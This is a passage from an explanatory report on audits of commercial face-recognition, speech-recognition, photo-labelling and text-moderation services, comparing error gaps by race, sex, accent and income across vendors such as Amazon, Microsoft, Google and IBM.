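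Amazon also said that it could not reproduce the results. Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that her method had been public since her 2017 thesis and that IBM and Microsoft had both rebuilt comparable data from the published description. This seems a fair answer on the method, but it doesn't show how well Amazon's November version performed, which needed a new test.

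### Five tasks instead of one

That test came in October 2019. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) compared Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a vendor that no earlier audit had covered, on five tasks: guessing gender, guessing age, naming a celebrity, recognising a smile and finding the face in the picture. The test set, CelebSET, contains ten smiling and ten unsmiling photographs of each of 80 celebrities, with 20 celebrities from each combination of sex and lighter or darker skin.

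The table gives the difference in accuracy between the best and the worst of the four groups, in percentage points.

| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Age (within eight years) | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Celebrity's name | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

On gender, Microsoft's overall accuracy of 99.94% means one mistake in 1,600 pictures, and Amazon's 99.75% means four. Clarifai's gap was about as large as Microsoft's had been in 2017. So the improvement at Microsoft and Amazon carried over to photographs outside the original benchmark, which counts against the suspicion that they had merely tuned their services to its 1,270 politicians. This evidence is not conclusive, because CelebSET comes from a public collection of celebrity photographs, and a vendor could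 easily have trained on some of the same pictures or at least the same faces.

The gains did not extend to age. Both audited vendors guessed the ages of women with darker skin far less accurately than those of the group they did best on. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that the audits cover. The comparison with Clarifai partly fits this. Clarifai had the largest gap on gender, the audited task, but the smallest gap on three of the other four tasks, so Microsoft and Amazon were not fairer on every task.

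However, nobody had measured the other four gaps before the first audit, and Microsoft's change log records improvements to the age label in May 2018 and April 2019. Higher overall accuracy evidently hadn't closed the age gap by October. The groups in CelebSET also differ in age, with an average of 32 for the women with lighter skin and 41 for the men with darker skin. If a service guesses some ages less accurately than others, this difference accounts for part of the age gap. And with only 20 people in each group, a few unusual faces can shift the results.

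### What a test set costs the people in it

*Saving Face* is mostly about the harm an audit can do. Testing a service on a group requires photographs of that group, and the people in them lose some privacy. The source collection for CelebSET had so few pictures of Black celebrities that each one was twice as likely to end up in the test set as a picture of a white celebrity. None of the 80 celebrities in the test set had agreed to take part. As public figures they had little legal ground to object, and the researchers had no practical way to ask them.

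Vendors have the same problem on a larger scale when they respond to an audit by collecting more varied faces. IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces from photographs on Flickr. The photographs' licences allowed reuse, but neither the photographers nor the people pictured had consented to face-recognition research.

Raji and colleagues describe a second conflict, over how to group people. Any fixed set of groups leaves someone out, even one that combines sex and skin colour. A vendor could close every gap in CelebSET by improving only on older men with darker skin, while still failing younger men with darker skin.

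Other researchers need the details of a test to interpret its results, but if auditors publish the pictures, vendors can train on them, and the test then measures very little. Vendors can also make themselves harder to audit. IBM removed facial recognition from its public service in September 2019, and Kairos put its services behind an expensive paywall after *Actionable Auditing* named it. Raji and colleagues accept that these restrictions stop some developers from using a flawed product. But business customers may go on using it, and outsiders can no longer check it cheaply.

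They also question whether gender classification deserved so much effort. A perfectly accurate classifier would still have no correct label for non-binary people, and could still support stereotyped advertising or more harmful uses. For these reasons, they would let a bad audit result stop a product but would not let a good one justify it, and they call passing the test "a very low bar not to be caught tripping over".

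### Who still sells these labels

Two of the three vendors in Gender Shades have since stopped selling gender labels. In June 2020, during the protests against police racism in the United States, IBM left the face-recognition market and shut down its service. That month Amazon paused police use of its face recognition for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until a federal law regulated it.

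Microsoft went further two years later. It closed its labels for gender, age, emotion, smile, facial hair, hair and make-up to new customers on 21 June 2022, and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. It cited, among other reasons, the risk that customers would use them to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. Microsoft's gender classifier had by then performed best in both audits that followed Gender Shades, so a large error gap can hardly have been the motive. Microsoft still sells face matching, but customers must now register and get approval to use it. The change log, which runs to March 2026, shows no return of the withdrawn labels. Most of its recent entries concern liveness detection, which checks that a real person, not a photograph, is in front of the camera.

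Amazon still sells all three contested kinds of label. In September 2026 the AWS reference page for developers listed gender, an age range and emotions among the attributes Rekognition can return. Amazon cautions there that an emotion label describes how a face looks, not what the person feels, so someone pretending to be sad may well be labelled "sad". In April 2026 Amazon closed two other Rekognition features to new customers, one for analysing live video and one for moderating images in bulk. Rekognition's other features remain available, according to the notice in AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Image*.

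The developer who wants to count men and women in a shopping centre can therefore still buy gender labels from Amazon, but not from Microsoft or IBM. Nobody can now repeat the original Gender Shades audit on Microsoft's or IBM's service.

### Matching faces is a different problem

Face recognition is still sold more widely than gender classification, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests it regularly. A gender classifier assigns a category to a single face, whereas a recognition algorithm compares two photographs and returns a similarity score. The customer decides how high the score must be to count as a match.

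Face matching can produce two kinds of error. In a false negative, the algorithm fails to connect two photographs of the same person. In a false positive, it connects photographs of two different people. Raising the threshold for a match reduces false positives but increases false negatives. AWS reported in its rebuttal that a 99% threshold had produced no false positives in a test with a million images, but it did not say how many true matches that threshold would have missed.

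The consequences of an error depend on the use. A false negative on a phone usually means trying again, as Patrick Grother of NIST points out, while a false positive in a police search can put an innocent person on a list of suspects. Match scores are not probabilities, and each developer uses its own scale, so a threshold of 99 for one vendor's system can't be applied to another's.

Bias enters because a system normally applies the same similarity threshold to everybody. If an algorithm gives pairs of unrelated East Asian women higher similarity scores than pairs of unrelated European women, that threshold will produce more false positives among the East Asian women. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives different causes for false negatives and false positives. False negatives depend heavily on the photograph, for instance on whether the camera underexposes dark skin or points too low for a tall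 person. False positives occur even with excellent photographs, and one possible cause is that the training data contained too few people from a group.

In 2019 NIST found that false positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, and false negative rates by factors below 3. False positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian people and least common for eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China reversed this pattern.

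The differences between vendors are still very large. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes a test in which algorithms search for 654,431 people, grouped by sex and four regions of birth, in a gallery of about 350,000. Only some of the people searched for are in the gallery. In one highlighted example, an algorithm returns false matches for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for eastern European women. In another, the ratio is about 19 for West African women. But for one algorithm, no group's rate is more than 3 times that of eastern European women.

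These ratios need some care, because the gallery contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 eastern European women and only 10,675 West African women. More people in the gallery means more chances of a false match. If a single comparison goes wrong with probability f, and the search consists of N separate comparisons, then

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − f)^N

When f is one in a million, a search produces a false match 2.8% of the time among the eastern European women and 9.0% of the time among the East Asian women, although the algorithm is equally good at telling individuals apart in both groups.

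If false matches are rare and nearly always occur within a group, the size of the gallery accounts for a factor of about 3.4 in the East Asian ratio, and the algorithm for the remaining factor of about 60. On the same assumption, the ratio of 19 for West African women understates the difference, because the gallery contains fewer possible false matches for them. In a balanced gallery, the ratio would be nearer 50. A ratio of 3 for East Asian women could come from the gallery alone. This correction is rough because some algorithms do not search by making separate comparisons, and the gallery holds several photographs of some people.

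NIST's one-to-one tests avoid the problem by directly comparing pairs of people who share a sex, age group and region of birth. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 such pairs match falsely overall, then reports how much each group's rate differs from that.

A customer choosing between face-recognition vendors can thus learn much more than a buyer of gender labels could in 2017. But the algorithms in NIST's tables are prototypes submitted by developers and may not be the models behind a vendor's online service. AWS said in 2019 that Rekognition could not be downloaded for testing outside its cloud. For such a service, a low ratio in NIST's tables is useful only if the vendor confirms that the service runs the same model.

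## Speech recognition services and American speakers by race

Speech recognition services turn recordings into text. Doctors use them to dictate medical records, employers to assess recorded job interviews, and courts to help transcribe hearings. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. All five services made nearly twice as many errors on the Black speakers as on the white speakers. A transcript, unlike a gender label, can be mostly right, so this kind of audit needs a different measure of error.

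### Word error rate

To score a transcript, auditors line it up with one that a person made from the same recording. With S words replaced, D left out and I added, and N words in the human transcript, the word error rate (WER) is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a caller says "she was waiting at the bus stop" and the service returns "she waiting at the best stop now". It left out "was", replaced "bus" with "best" and added "now". That makes three errors on seven spoken words, a WER of 3/7, or 43%. Added words count as errors but do not increase N, so a service that adds enough words can have a WER above 100%.

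Word error rate (WER) treats all words alike. *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (Li, Cohen and Pakhomov, 2024) gives the example of a speaker who says "on the on the rise" and a service that writes "on the rise". The transcript keeps the meaning but drops two of the five words, for a WER of 40%. (The paper prints 67%, which comes from dividing by the three words in the transcript.) Writing "best" for "bus" adds only one error but could send a driver to the wrong place.

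The result also depends on how the auditors clean the transcripts. Koenecke and colleagues changed "aks" to "ask" in the human transcripts, because no service spells the word the way some speakers pronounce it. They also changed "gonna" to "going to" and deleted swear words and fillers such as "um", which some services leave out. Without these steps, differences in spelling and house style would have counted as recognition errors.

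### Five services and 115 speakers

The researchers ran their tests in spring 2019, according to Stanford News' *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret black speakers*. Four of the companies sold speech recognition over the internet. Apple offered its version free to app developers, so the researchers built an iPhone app to test it. They could not find out whether Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa voice assistants used the models they had tested.

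The 73 Black speakers came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a collection of recorded interviews. African American English is a variety of English with its own regular pronunciation and grammar, and Black Americans use it to varying degrees. The CORAAL interviews took place in Washington, DC; the mid-sized city of Rochester, New York; and Princeville, a nearly all-Black rural town in North Carolina. The 42 white speakers came from a similar collection, Voices of California, with interviews from Sacramento and rural Humboldt County.

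Koenecke and colleagues extracted clips of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee speaks. They then selected clips so that the two groups had similar distributions of speaker age, speaker sex and clip length. This left 2,141 clips in each group, 19.8 hours in total.

| | Black speakers | White speakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WER, Microsoft (best overall) | 27% | 15% |
| WER, Apple (worst overall) | 45% | 23% |
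| WER, average of the five services | 35% | 19% |
| Men, average of the five | 41% | 21% |
| Women, average of the five | 30% | 17% |
| Recordings with an average WER above 50% | 23% | 1.6% |

The most accurate service for Black speakers still made more errors on their speech than the least accurate service for white speakers made on theirs. So a developer could not have given Black users the accuracy that white users had by changing vendors. The choice of vendor still mattered more for Black speakers, since moving from Apple to Microsoft would have prevented 18 errors per hundred words for them and 8 for white speakers. Apple may have done worst because it transcribes speech as it arrives, whereas the others seem to process the whole recording first.

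The last row shows a much larger difference than the averages do. If a transcript with a WER above 50% is useless, Black speakers got useless transcripts about 14 times as often. The researchers averaged the five services' error rates on each recording, so this is not quite a count of systemic failures. One or two services may still have produced a usable transcript of a recording with a bad average.

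Black men had the highest error rates in speech recognition, whereas women with darker skin had the highest in the face audits. The gap between Black men and white women was 24 percentage points, compared with 16 between Black and white speakers overall and 7 or 8 between men and women. Earlier research found that men tend to speak more informally in conversation, with more shortened words and hesitations.

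The error rates also differ widely between places. The table gives the median over recordings, again using the average of the five services.

| Place | Speakers | Median WER | Dialect density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Princeville | 21 (Black) | 38% | 0.19 |
| Washington, DC | 39 (Black) | 31% | 0.088 |
| Rochester | 13 (Black) | 20% | 0.047 |
| Sacramento | 17 (white) | 18% | not measured |
| Humboldt County | 25 (white) | 15% | not measured |

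Dialect density is the number of features of African American English in a recording divided by the number of words. A linguist counted these features in 50 recordings from each of the three eastern places. One Princeville speaker, for instance, said of a company that "it done changed name". The full sentence has 13 words and five features, including "done" for a completed action and the missing plural ending on "name", so its density is 5/13, or 0.38.

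The three places rank in the same order by density of dialect features as by error rate. The Rochester speakers used few of these features, and the services transcribed their speech almost as accurately as that of the Californians. This suggests that the services have trouble with a way of speaking that many, but not all, Black Americans share. However, only 13 speakers were from Rochester, too few for the researchers to tell whether the city is typical.

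All the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the East, so region could explain some of the gap. Koenecke and colleagues think it explains little, because error rates rise with dialect density and because two quite different parts of California had similar rates. Comparing Black and white speakers from the same region would have provided better evidence.

### Vocabulary, grammar or sound

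Speech recognition systems of that period generally combined an acoustic model, which identifies the speech sounds in a recording, with a language model, which estimates which words are likely to follow one another. The language model helps the system choose between "bus stop" and "best stop" when the sound is unclear. Koenecke and colleagues tried to find out which part was failing, without access to either.

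The researchers first examined vocabulary, since a service may be unable to write a word that is not on its list. The lists were not available, so they rebuilt one for each service from all the words in its transcripts. Google's list contained 8,852 words, which covered 98.7% of the words the Black speakers said and 98.6% of those the white speakers said. Coverage was between 98% and 99% for the other services too, so missing words cannot explain the gap.

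Next they looked at word order and grammar, using a measure called perplexity. It is roughly the number of continuations that a language model finds reasonable at each point in a sentence. For a text of N words, with P(i) as the probability that the model gave to word i after seeing the words before it,

perplexity = exp( −[log P(2) + log P(3) + … + log P(N)] / (N − 1) )

A language model that gives every next word a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. The researchers could not access the vendors' own language models, so they used three public ones. All three predicted the Black speakers' words better than the white speakers' words. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a perplexity of 45 for the Black speakers and 55 for the white speakers.

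This is partly because the Black speakers used fewer different words (5,651 against 6,280), which makes the next word easier to guess. But the same models did badly on some African American English grammar. GPT-2's perplexity, for example, was 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor". Such sentences were too rare to outweigh the effect of the smaller vocabulary.

The last test held the words constant. The researchers found 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same sex and about the same age had both said.

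| Identical phrases | Black speakers | White speakers | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple | 28% | 12% | 2.3 |
| IBM | 21% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Google | 17% | 11% | 1.5 |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% | 2.3 |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% | 1.9 |

When Black and white speakers said the same words, the services still made about twice as many errors on the Black speakers, so vocabulary and grammar can't explain that gap. Koenecke and colleagues conclude that the gap arises mainly in the acoustic models, probably because the vendors trained them on too little speech by Black people. The conclusion about the acoustic models is well supported, but the explanation for it is a reasonable guess, since nobody outside the companies has seen the training data.

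The paper also calls the gap "equally large" on identical phrases, but this is true only of the ratio of error rates. The average gap falls from 16 percentage points to about 10. The test shows that pronunciation is enough to produce a gap, but it could hardly have detected a further contribution from grammar, because phrases used by both groups will seldom contain grammar that only one group uses. It also doesn't control for recording equipment.

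### Cassette tapes and missing verbs

The interviewers in Princeville recorded on cassette tapes in 2004, while the other four sets of interviews were recorded digitally from 2014 to 2017. Koenecke and colleagues consider this difference unlikely to have affected the main results. Li and colleagues used Whisper, an OpenAI speech recognition model that anyone can download, to test how much it matters.

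On single utterances from the Princeville interviews, Whisper's WER was 56%, compared with 25% to 27% on CORAAL interviews from two places in Georgia. Li and colleagues also tested it on 316 utterances by Black residents of Princeville from a professionally recorded documentary about the town, and the WER was 29%. The speakers in the film may not be the ones who were interviewed, and they may have spoken more carefully. Still, a difference of 27 points within one small town suggests that poor audio quality in the interviews accounts for much of their error rate.

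This weakens the link between dialect density and errors, because the place with the highest density also had the worst recordings. It doesn't remove the racial gap, since the Washington interviews were recorded digitally and still had a median WER of 31%, far above Sacramento's 18%.

Grammar also matters more than the 2020 tests suggested. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, compared utterances within CORAAL, so every speaker was Black. They looked at two features. Speakers of African American English may leave out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", and, like speakers of other varieties, may shorten the consonants at the end of a word, as in "tes'" for "test". The researchers ran 10,036 utterances through five freely available systems, including a small version of Whisper.

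Utterances with a missing "is" or "are" had a word error rate (WER) 9.7 to 13.6 points higher, depending on the system. Shortened consonants made the system more likely to get the word containing them wrong, but they raised the WER of the whole utterance by at most about 3 points, and for most systems this increase disappeared in stricter analyses. When both features occurred together, the combined effect was roughly the sum of the two.

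A feature of grammar therefore raised the error rate more than a feature of pronunciation did, which is hard to explain by sound alone. But some of the increase may come from how WER is calculated. If a system writes "she is happy" for "she happy", that counts as one error on two words, even though the meaning is the same. The measurement of shortened consonants was also unreliable. Two human annotators agreed on only 60% of the words they both checked, and the software that labelled the data did no better. Such noise tends to make a real effect look smaller.

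Grammar can't account for most of the gap that Koenecke and colleagues found. Their linguist counted an average of 0.5 grammatical features and 3.5 pronunciation features in recordings that averaged 47 words. If each grammatical feature caused one extra error, the word error rate would rise by about 1 percentage point, but the gap is 16 points. But grammar matters a great deal for a speaker who uses these grammatical features often, or in a sentence where the verb is important.

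Commercial services also have trouble with grammar. Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested Google's service and an open system on habitual "be", which marks something that happens regularly, as in "he be working late". According to Mojarad and Tang's summary, both systems made more errors on habitual "be" and the words around it than on other uses of "be".

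Training on more speech by Black people is the obvious remedy, but so far it has only partly helped. When Li and colleagues trained Whisper further on CORAAL, its average WER fell from 34% to 27%, but on the Princeville film it rose to 82%. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) found that such training reduced the bias in transcripts of tutoring sessions without removing it. In their study, software graded the tutors' teaching from the transcripts. It rated Black tutors' teaching talk above white tutors' when given human transcripts, but that advantage disappeared with machine transcripts, and the grades alone would not have shown that speech recognition was the cause.

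### Four groups from one region

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problems of region and equipment. All the speakers were long-term residents of the Pacific Northwest, and the recordings are of consistently high quality. The study appeared in October 2025, but the researchers tested the four services in 2022.

The 16 speakers were two men and two women from each of four groups: African American, Caucasian American, ChicanX (Americans of Mexican descent) and Yakama (a Native American people of Washington State). They read lists of words, saying each word in the sentence "write ___ today". The table gives the word error rate (WER).

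| Speakers | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| African American | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| Caucasian American | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| ChicanX | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Yakama | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% | 21% |

In Scott and colleagues' table, the gap between African American and Caucasian speakers is 10 points at Apple and Google, 2 points at Amazon and zero at IBM. The group with the highest error rate also varies. It is African American speakers at Google and ChicanX speakers at Amazon and IBM, while three groups tie at Apple. Scott and colleagues nonetheless say that the gaps "remained consistent across systems" and infer that the services share a bias. None of the services, however, does better on another group than on the Caucasian speakers.

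Choosing a vendor by its average error rate would work well here, since Amazon has the lowest error rate for every group. But a developer who had read only about Black and white speakers might have picked IBM as the fairest service, even though its error gap across all four groups is the largest, at 14 points.

Four speakers per group is a very small sample. If one of them has an error rate 20 points above the other three, the group's average rises by 5 points, which equals the difference between the African American and Caucasian means. IBM's 35% for ChicanX speakers could come from three people at 21% and one at 77%. Having several thousand words per group doesn't solve this, because they come from the same four people. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about the sample. One lists four speakers in each group, and another lists three African American and five Yakama speakers.

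Error rates on the test sentences are hard to compare with those from interviews. Two of the three words never change, so a service that always got "write" and "today" right but always missed the middle word would have an error rate of 33%. The services also had no context to help identify that word.

The paper attributes the gaps mainly to vowel pronunciation, such as pronouncing "cot" and "caught" differently. The evidence for this is weak. Of Apple's 1,854 errors on the African American speakers, only 13 coincided with the three features that the paper counts in detail. The identical phrases in the 2020 study are stronger evidence that the acoustic models are responsible.

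### Accents and newer services

The services that Koenecke and colleagues tested have since changed. For example, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Transcribe-1.5* (2026) announces a new transcription model and advertises its average WER across 43 languages. The vendors have been less open about their error rates by race. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with what companies disclose, classifies the 2020 finding as one the five vendors disclosed "neither before nor after". Some vendors may have improved their services anyway, but outsiders would need new tests to know.

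Newer audits of several vendors have mostly looked at accents and first languages. Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry, I Didn’t Catch That*, asked 78 people in the United States to say "I'm on" followed by each of 29 San Francisco street names. They sent the recordings to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Deepgram, a company that specialises in speech recognition. Some of these models are commercial services and others are free to download. On average the models got 44% of the street names wrong. (Together AI's *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026), a later summary of the same study, gives 39%.)

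The models recognised 64% of the names spoken by people whose primary language was English and 46% of those spoken by people with another primary language. Models from all four developers did worse on the second group. The researchers had checked by ear that the speakers pronounced the names recognisably. The groups were small, with 19 people giving English as their sole primary language and 10 not listing English at all.

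This study also shows that a taxi company comparing vendors by WER alone would underestimate how often they get street names wrong. The largest version of Whisper had a WER of 14% on these sentences but got 27% of the street names wrong, because the names are harder to transcribe than common words like "I'm on". To estimate the consequences, Zhou and colleagues looked up a smaller Whisper model's transcripts in Google Maps. The places it found were on average 1.26 miles from the intended street for English speakers and 2.4 miles for the others.

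Some products now use speech-to-speech models, which take a spoken question and answer aloud without a transcript. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, audited two of these models, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live, which outsiders can test only through their inputs and outputs. Each model received 11,520 recordings, covering 120 short texts in 24 voices and four speaking styles, and answered a comprehension question about each text.

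| Correct answers by accent | gpt-realtime-2 | gemini-3.1-flash-live |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin | 88.1% | 89.8% |

The gaps of 5.7 and 4.8 points can't be compared directly with the larger WER gaps of 2020, because a model can mishear several words and still answer correctly. At both companies, the model answers wrongly about 1.9 times as often for Mandarin-accented voices as for General American voices. It is unknown whether the two models fail on the same questions, so for Mandarin-accented voices, the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right could be anywhere from 1.7% to 22.1%.

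A Google text-to-speech system produced all the voices. This lets every "speaker" say exactly the same sentences in the same acoustic conditions, but it also means the audit measures how the models handle one program's imitation of an accent. Shamsaie and Modarressi argue that the gap cannot come only from Google's model being tested on Google's voices, because OpenAI's model shows it too. That is true, but both models would make more errors if the program rendered Mandarin-accented English less clearly than a real speaker would. The paper's checks against real speech covered open models, not these two, and the authors accept that they have not ruled out such artefacts. The audit also has no African American voices, so it cannot update the 2020 results.

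Larger models have not reliably closed accent gaps. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, mostly open models but also Google's Chirp-3, on eight sets of recordings. In each set, the researchers compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 points, and it shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. Using the accent with the highest WER makes the gaps look larger than a typical speaker would experience. The systems also come from different developers with different aims, so the results don't show how the gaps change when one vendor updates its service.

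Developers often shrink a model before release to make it cheaper to run. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) tested the effect of this in a controlled experiment, *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*. They built a research system on Whisper and removed layers from it two at a time, retraining the part that connects it to a language model after each cut. Before any cuts, the system's word error rate (WER) was 27.2% for Black speakers, 20.6% for white speakers and 13.7% for Asian speakers. The first cut lowered the average over all speakers from 21.6% to 21.1% but raised the rate for Black speakers to 28.1%, an increase that a customer tracking only the average would have missed.

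## Photo-labelling and text-moderation services

Auditors have no single correct answer for many of the labels that commercial services give photographs and comments, whereas they can check a transcript against the words spoken. The labels "official", "smile" and "brown hair" might all be true of a congresswoman's portrait, and readers often disagree about whether a comment is hateful. Two services can therefore return different labels without either being plainly wrong, so the result of an audit depends partly on what the auditors count as a mistake.

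### Household objects in rich and poor homes

A photo-labelling service lists the objects and themes it detects in a picture. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues at Facebook tested services from Amazon, Clarifai, Google, IBM and Microsoft, along with one research model trained on public data. In February 2019 they ran each system on 20,455 photographs of 117 kinds of object from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries that records each household's income. Human annotators then judged whether any of a system's five top-ranked labels matched the object's name in Dollar Street.

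For all six systems, accuracy was about 10% lower on photographs from homes with incomes below $50 a month than on those from homes with incomes above $3,500. (The paper's introduction says "error rate", which must be a mistake for "accuracy".) Average accuracy was 15 to 20 percentage points lower for photographs from Somalia and Burkina Faso than for photographs from the United States. Accuracy also rose with income among the 2,221 photographs from India, so income seems to matter within a country too.

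The paper mostly averages the six systems, so it doesn't rank the vendors. But it prints their labels for a few photographs, including two of soap:

| Service | Soap in Nepal ($288 a month) | Soap in the UK ($1,890 a month) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | food, confectionary, sweets, burger | sink, indoors, bottle, sink faucet |
| Clarifai | food, wood, cooking, delicious, healthy | people, faucet, healthcare, lavatory, wash closet |
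| Google | food, dish, cuisine, comfort food, spam | product, liquid, water, fluid, bathroom accessory |
| IBM | food, food product, turmeric, seasoning | gas tank, storage tank, toiletry, dispenser, soap dispenser |
| Microsoft | food, cheese, bread, cake, sandwich | toilet, design, art, sink |

Every service labelled the Nepalese soap as food, so a developer comparing vendors would have found them in agreement and might have trusted the answer. For the British soap, only IBM's list includes the word "soap", but most of the labels describe things that belong in a bathroom. The annotator decides whether "bathroom accessory" counts as correct. All the annotators lived in the United States, though DeVries and colleagues think this had very little effect.

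Some of the gap arises because Dollar Street labels some pictures by what the object is for, so "refrigerators" in poorer homes can be pots and pans that keep food cool. A service that answers "pot" has recognised the object but is marked wrong. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) gives the example of a straw mat labelled "bed", and adds a second label to each picture for the object it shows.

DeVries and colleagues also blame the training data. Three widely used public image collections contain few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, and their makers mostly used English search terms to find images. Searching for "wedding" in Hindi returns very different pictures from searching in English. The vendors' own training data may have had the same weakness.

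These results are for the services as they were in early 2019. Later work on Dollar Street has looked further into the causes. For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators compared about 14,000 of the photographs with typical pictures of the same object and noted differences in pose, size and style, and whether something blocked the view. Newer tests have their own problems with object names. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) matches "everyday shoes" to "running shoe" and "home" to "manufactured home" in order to score models limited to a fixed list of labels. A model that correctly labels a sandal could then be marked wrong.

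### Portraits of the US Congress

Correct labels can also treat groups differently. For *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020) collected the official portraits of members of the US Congress that convened in 2017. The portraits are very uniform. Everyone has the same job, wears business clothes and looks at the camera, usually in front of a plain background.

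Google's service gave the women an average of 5.3 labels about their bodies and physical traits, compared with 1.8 for the men. It gave the men 4.7 labels about occupations and the women 3. It labelled Senator Steve Daines "official", "businessperson" and "spokesperson", and Congresswoman Lucille Roybal-Allard "smiling", "television presenter" and "black hair". "Television presenter" was the only occupation it gave to women more often than to men.

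Few of these labels are false, and people who were shown 9,250 pictures that members of Congress had posted on Twitter mostly agreed with Google's labels. Schwemmer and colleagues therefore test whether a label appears equally often for men and women when the thing it describes is equally present, rather than whether the label is accurate. The label "hairstyle" fails this test badly, because Google applied it to more than half of the women and hardly any of the men, although by the researchers' count women were only 1.1 times as likely as men to have visible hair.

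The other two services had similar biases but used different labels. Amazon labelled men "attorney" and "executive", and women "teen", "girl" and "kid", although nobody in the portraits was younger than 34. Microsoft's labels for women included "girl", "cake" and "kitchen", with no cake or kitchen in the picture. An audit that counted only wrong labels would catch Microsoft's "kitchen" but miss Google's "brown hair", an accurate label that the service tends to give to women.

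Google gave the label "smile" to over 90% of the women and under 25% of the men, but one of the researchers counted smiles on 91% of the women and 86% of the men. By that count, Google's service missed at least 70% of the smiling men. Its labels were more accurate for women, but anyone who relied on them would still have concluded that congresswomen smile far more often than congressmen. Schwemmer and colleagues advise against using this label at all, because they found it hard to decide what counts as a smile.

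Google's service also missed women more often than it missed men. It recognised the woman in 75.5% of the congresswomen's portraits and the man in 85.8% of the congressmen's. In the Twitter pictures, it found 25.8% of the women and 45.3% of the men whom human coders saw. Google has since removed the distinction between men and women from its public services, so nobody can repeat that part of the test. Chen and colleagues' record of several vendors, covered in the next section, includes newer figures on gender gaps in labels for everyday photographs.

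### Harmless comments flagged, hateful ones missed

Websites use text-moderation services to find comments they may want to hide or delete. These services can mistakenly flag a harmless comment, which silences its writer, or miss a hateful one, which leaves its targets unprotected. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) measured both errors in five services between March and August 2024: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw.

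The texts came from four existing English datasets. The table shows two of them, in which half the texts are hateful. ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written sentences that insult a group without slurs, and Civil Comments contains longer comments written by people, with more explicit hate.

| Service | ToxiGen: accuracy | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed | Civil Comments: accuracy | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed |
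| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 70.4% | 7.2% | 51.9% | 92.2% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Google | 62.7% | 39.1% | 35.5% | 69.9% | 58.4% | 1.8% |
| Microsoft | 59.8% | 16.4% | 63.9% | 75.8% | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| OpenAI | 70.3% | 5.6% | 33.2% (should be about 54%) | 78.6% | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Perspective | 61.6% | 1.2% | 75.4% | 87.8% | 3.3% | 20.9% |

(When half the texts are hateful, accuracy is 100% minus the average of the two failure rates. OpenAI's printed rates on ToxiGen would give 80.6%. Its printed accuracy, and a second summary score in the paper, both imply that it missed about 54%.)

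On ToxiGen, Google and Perspective are almost equally accurate but make very different errors. Google flagged 39.1% of the harmless texts, while Perspective flagged almost none of them but missed three quarters of the hateful ones. Their error rates on harmless and hateful texts imply that they disagreed on at least 38% of the harmless texts and at least 40% of the hateful ones. Their overall accuracies alone would imply only that they disagreed on at least 1% of the texts.

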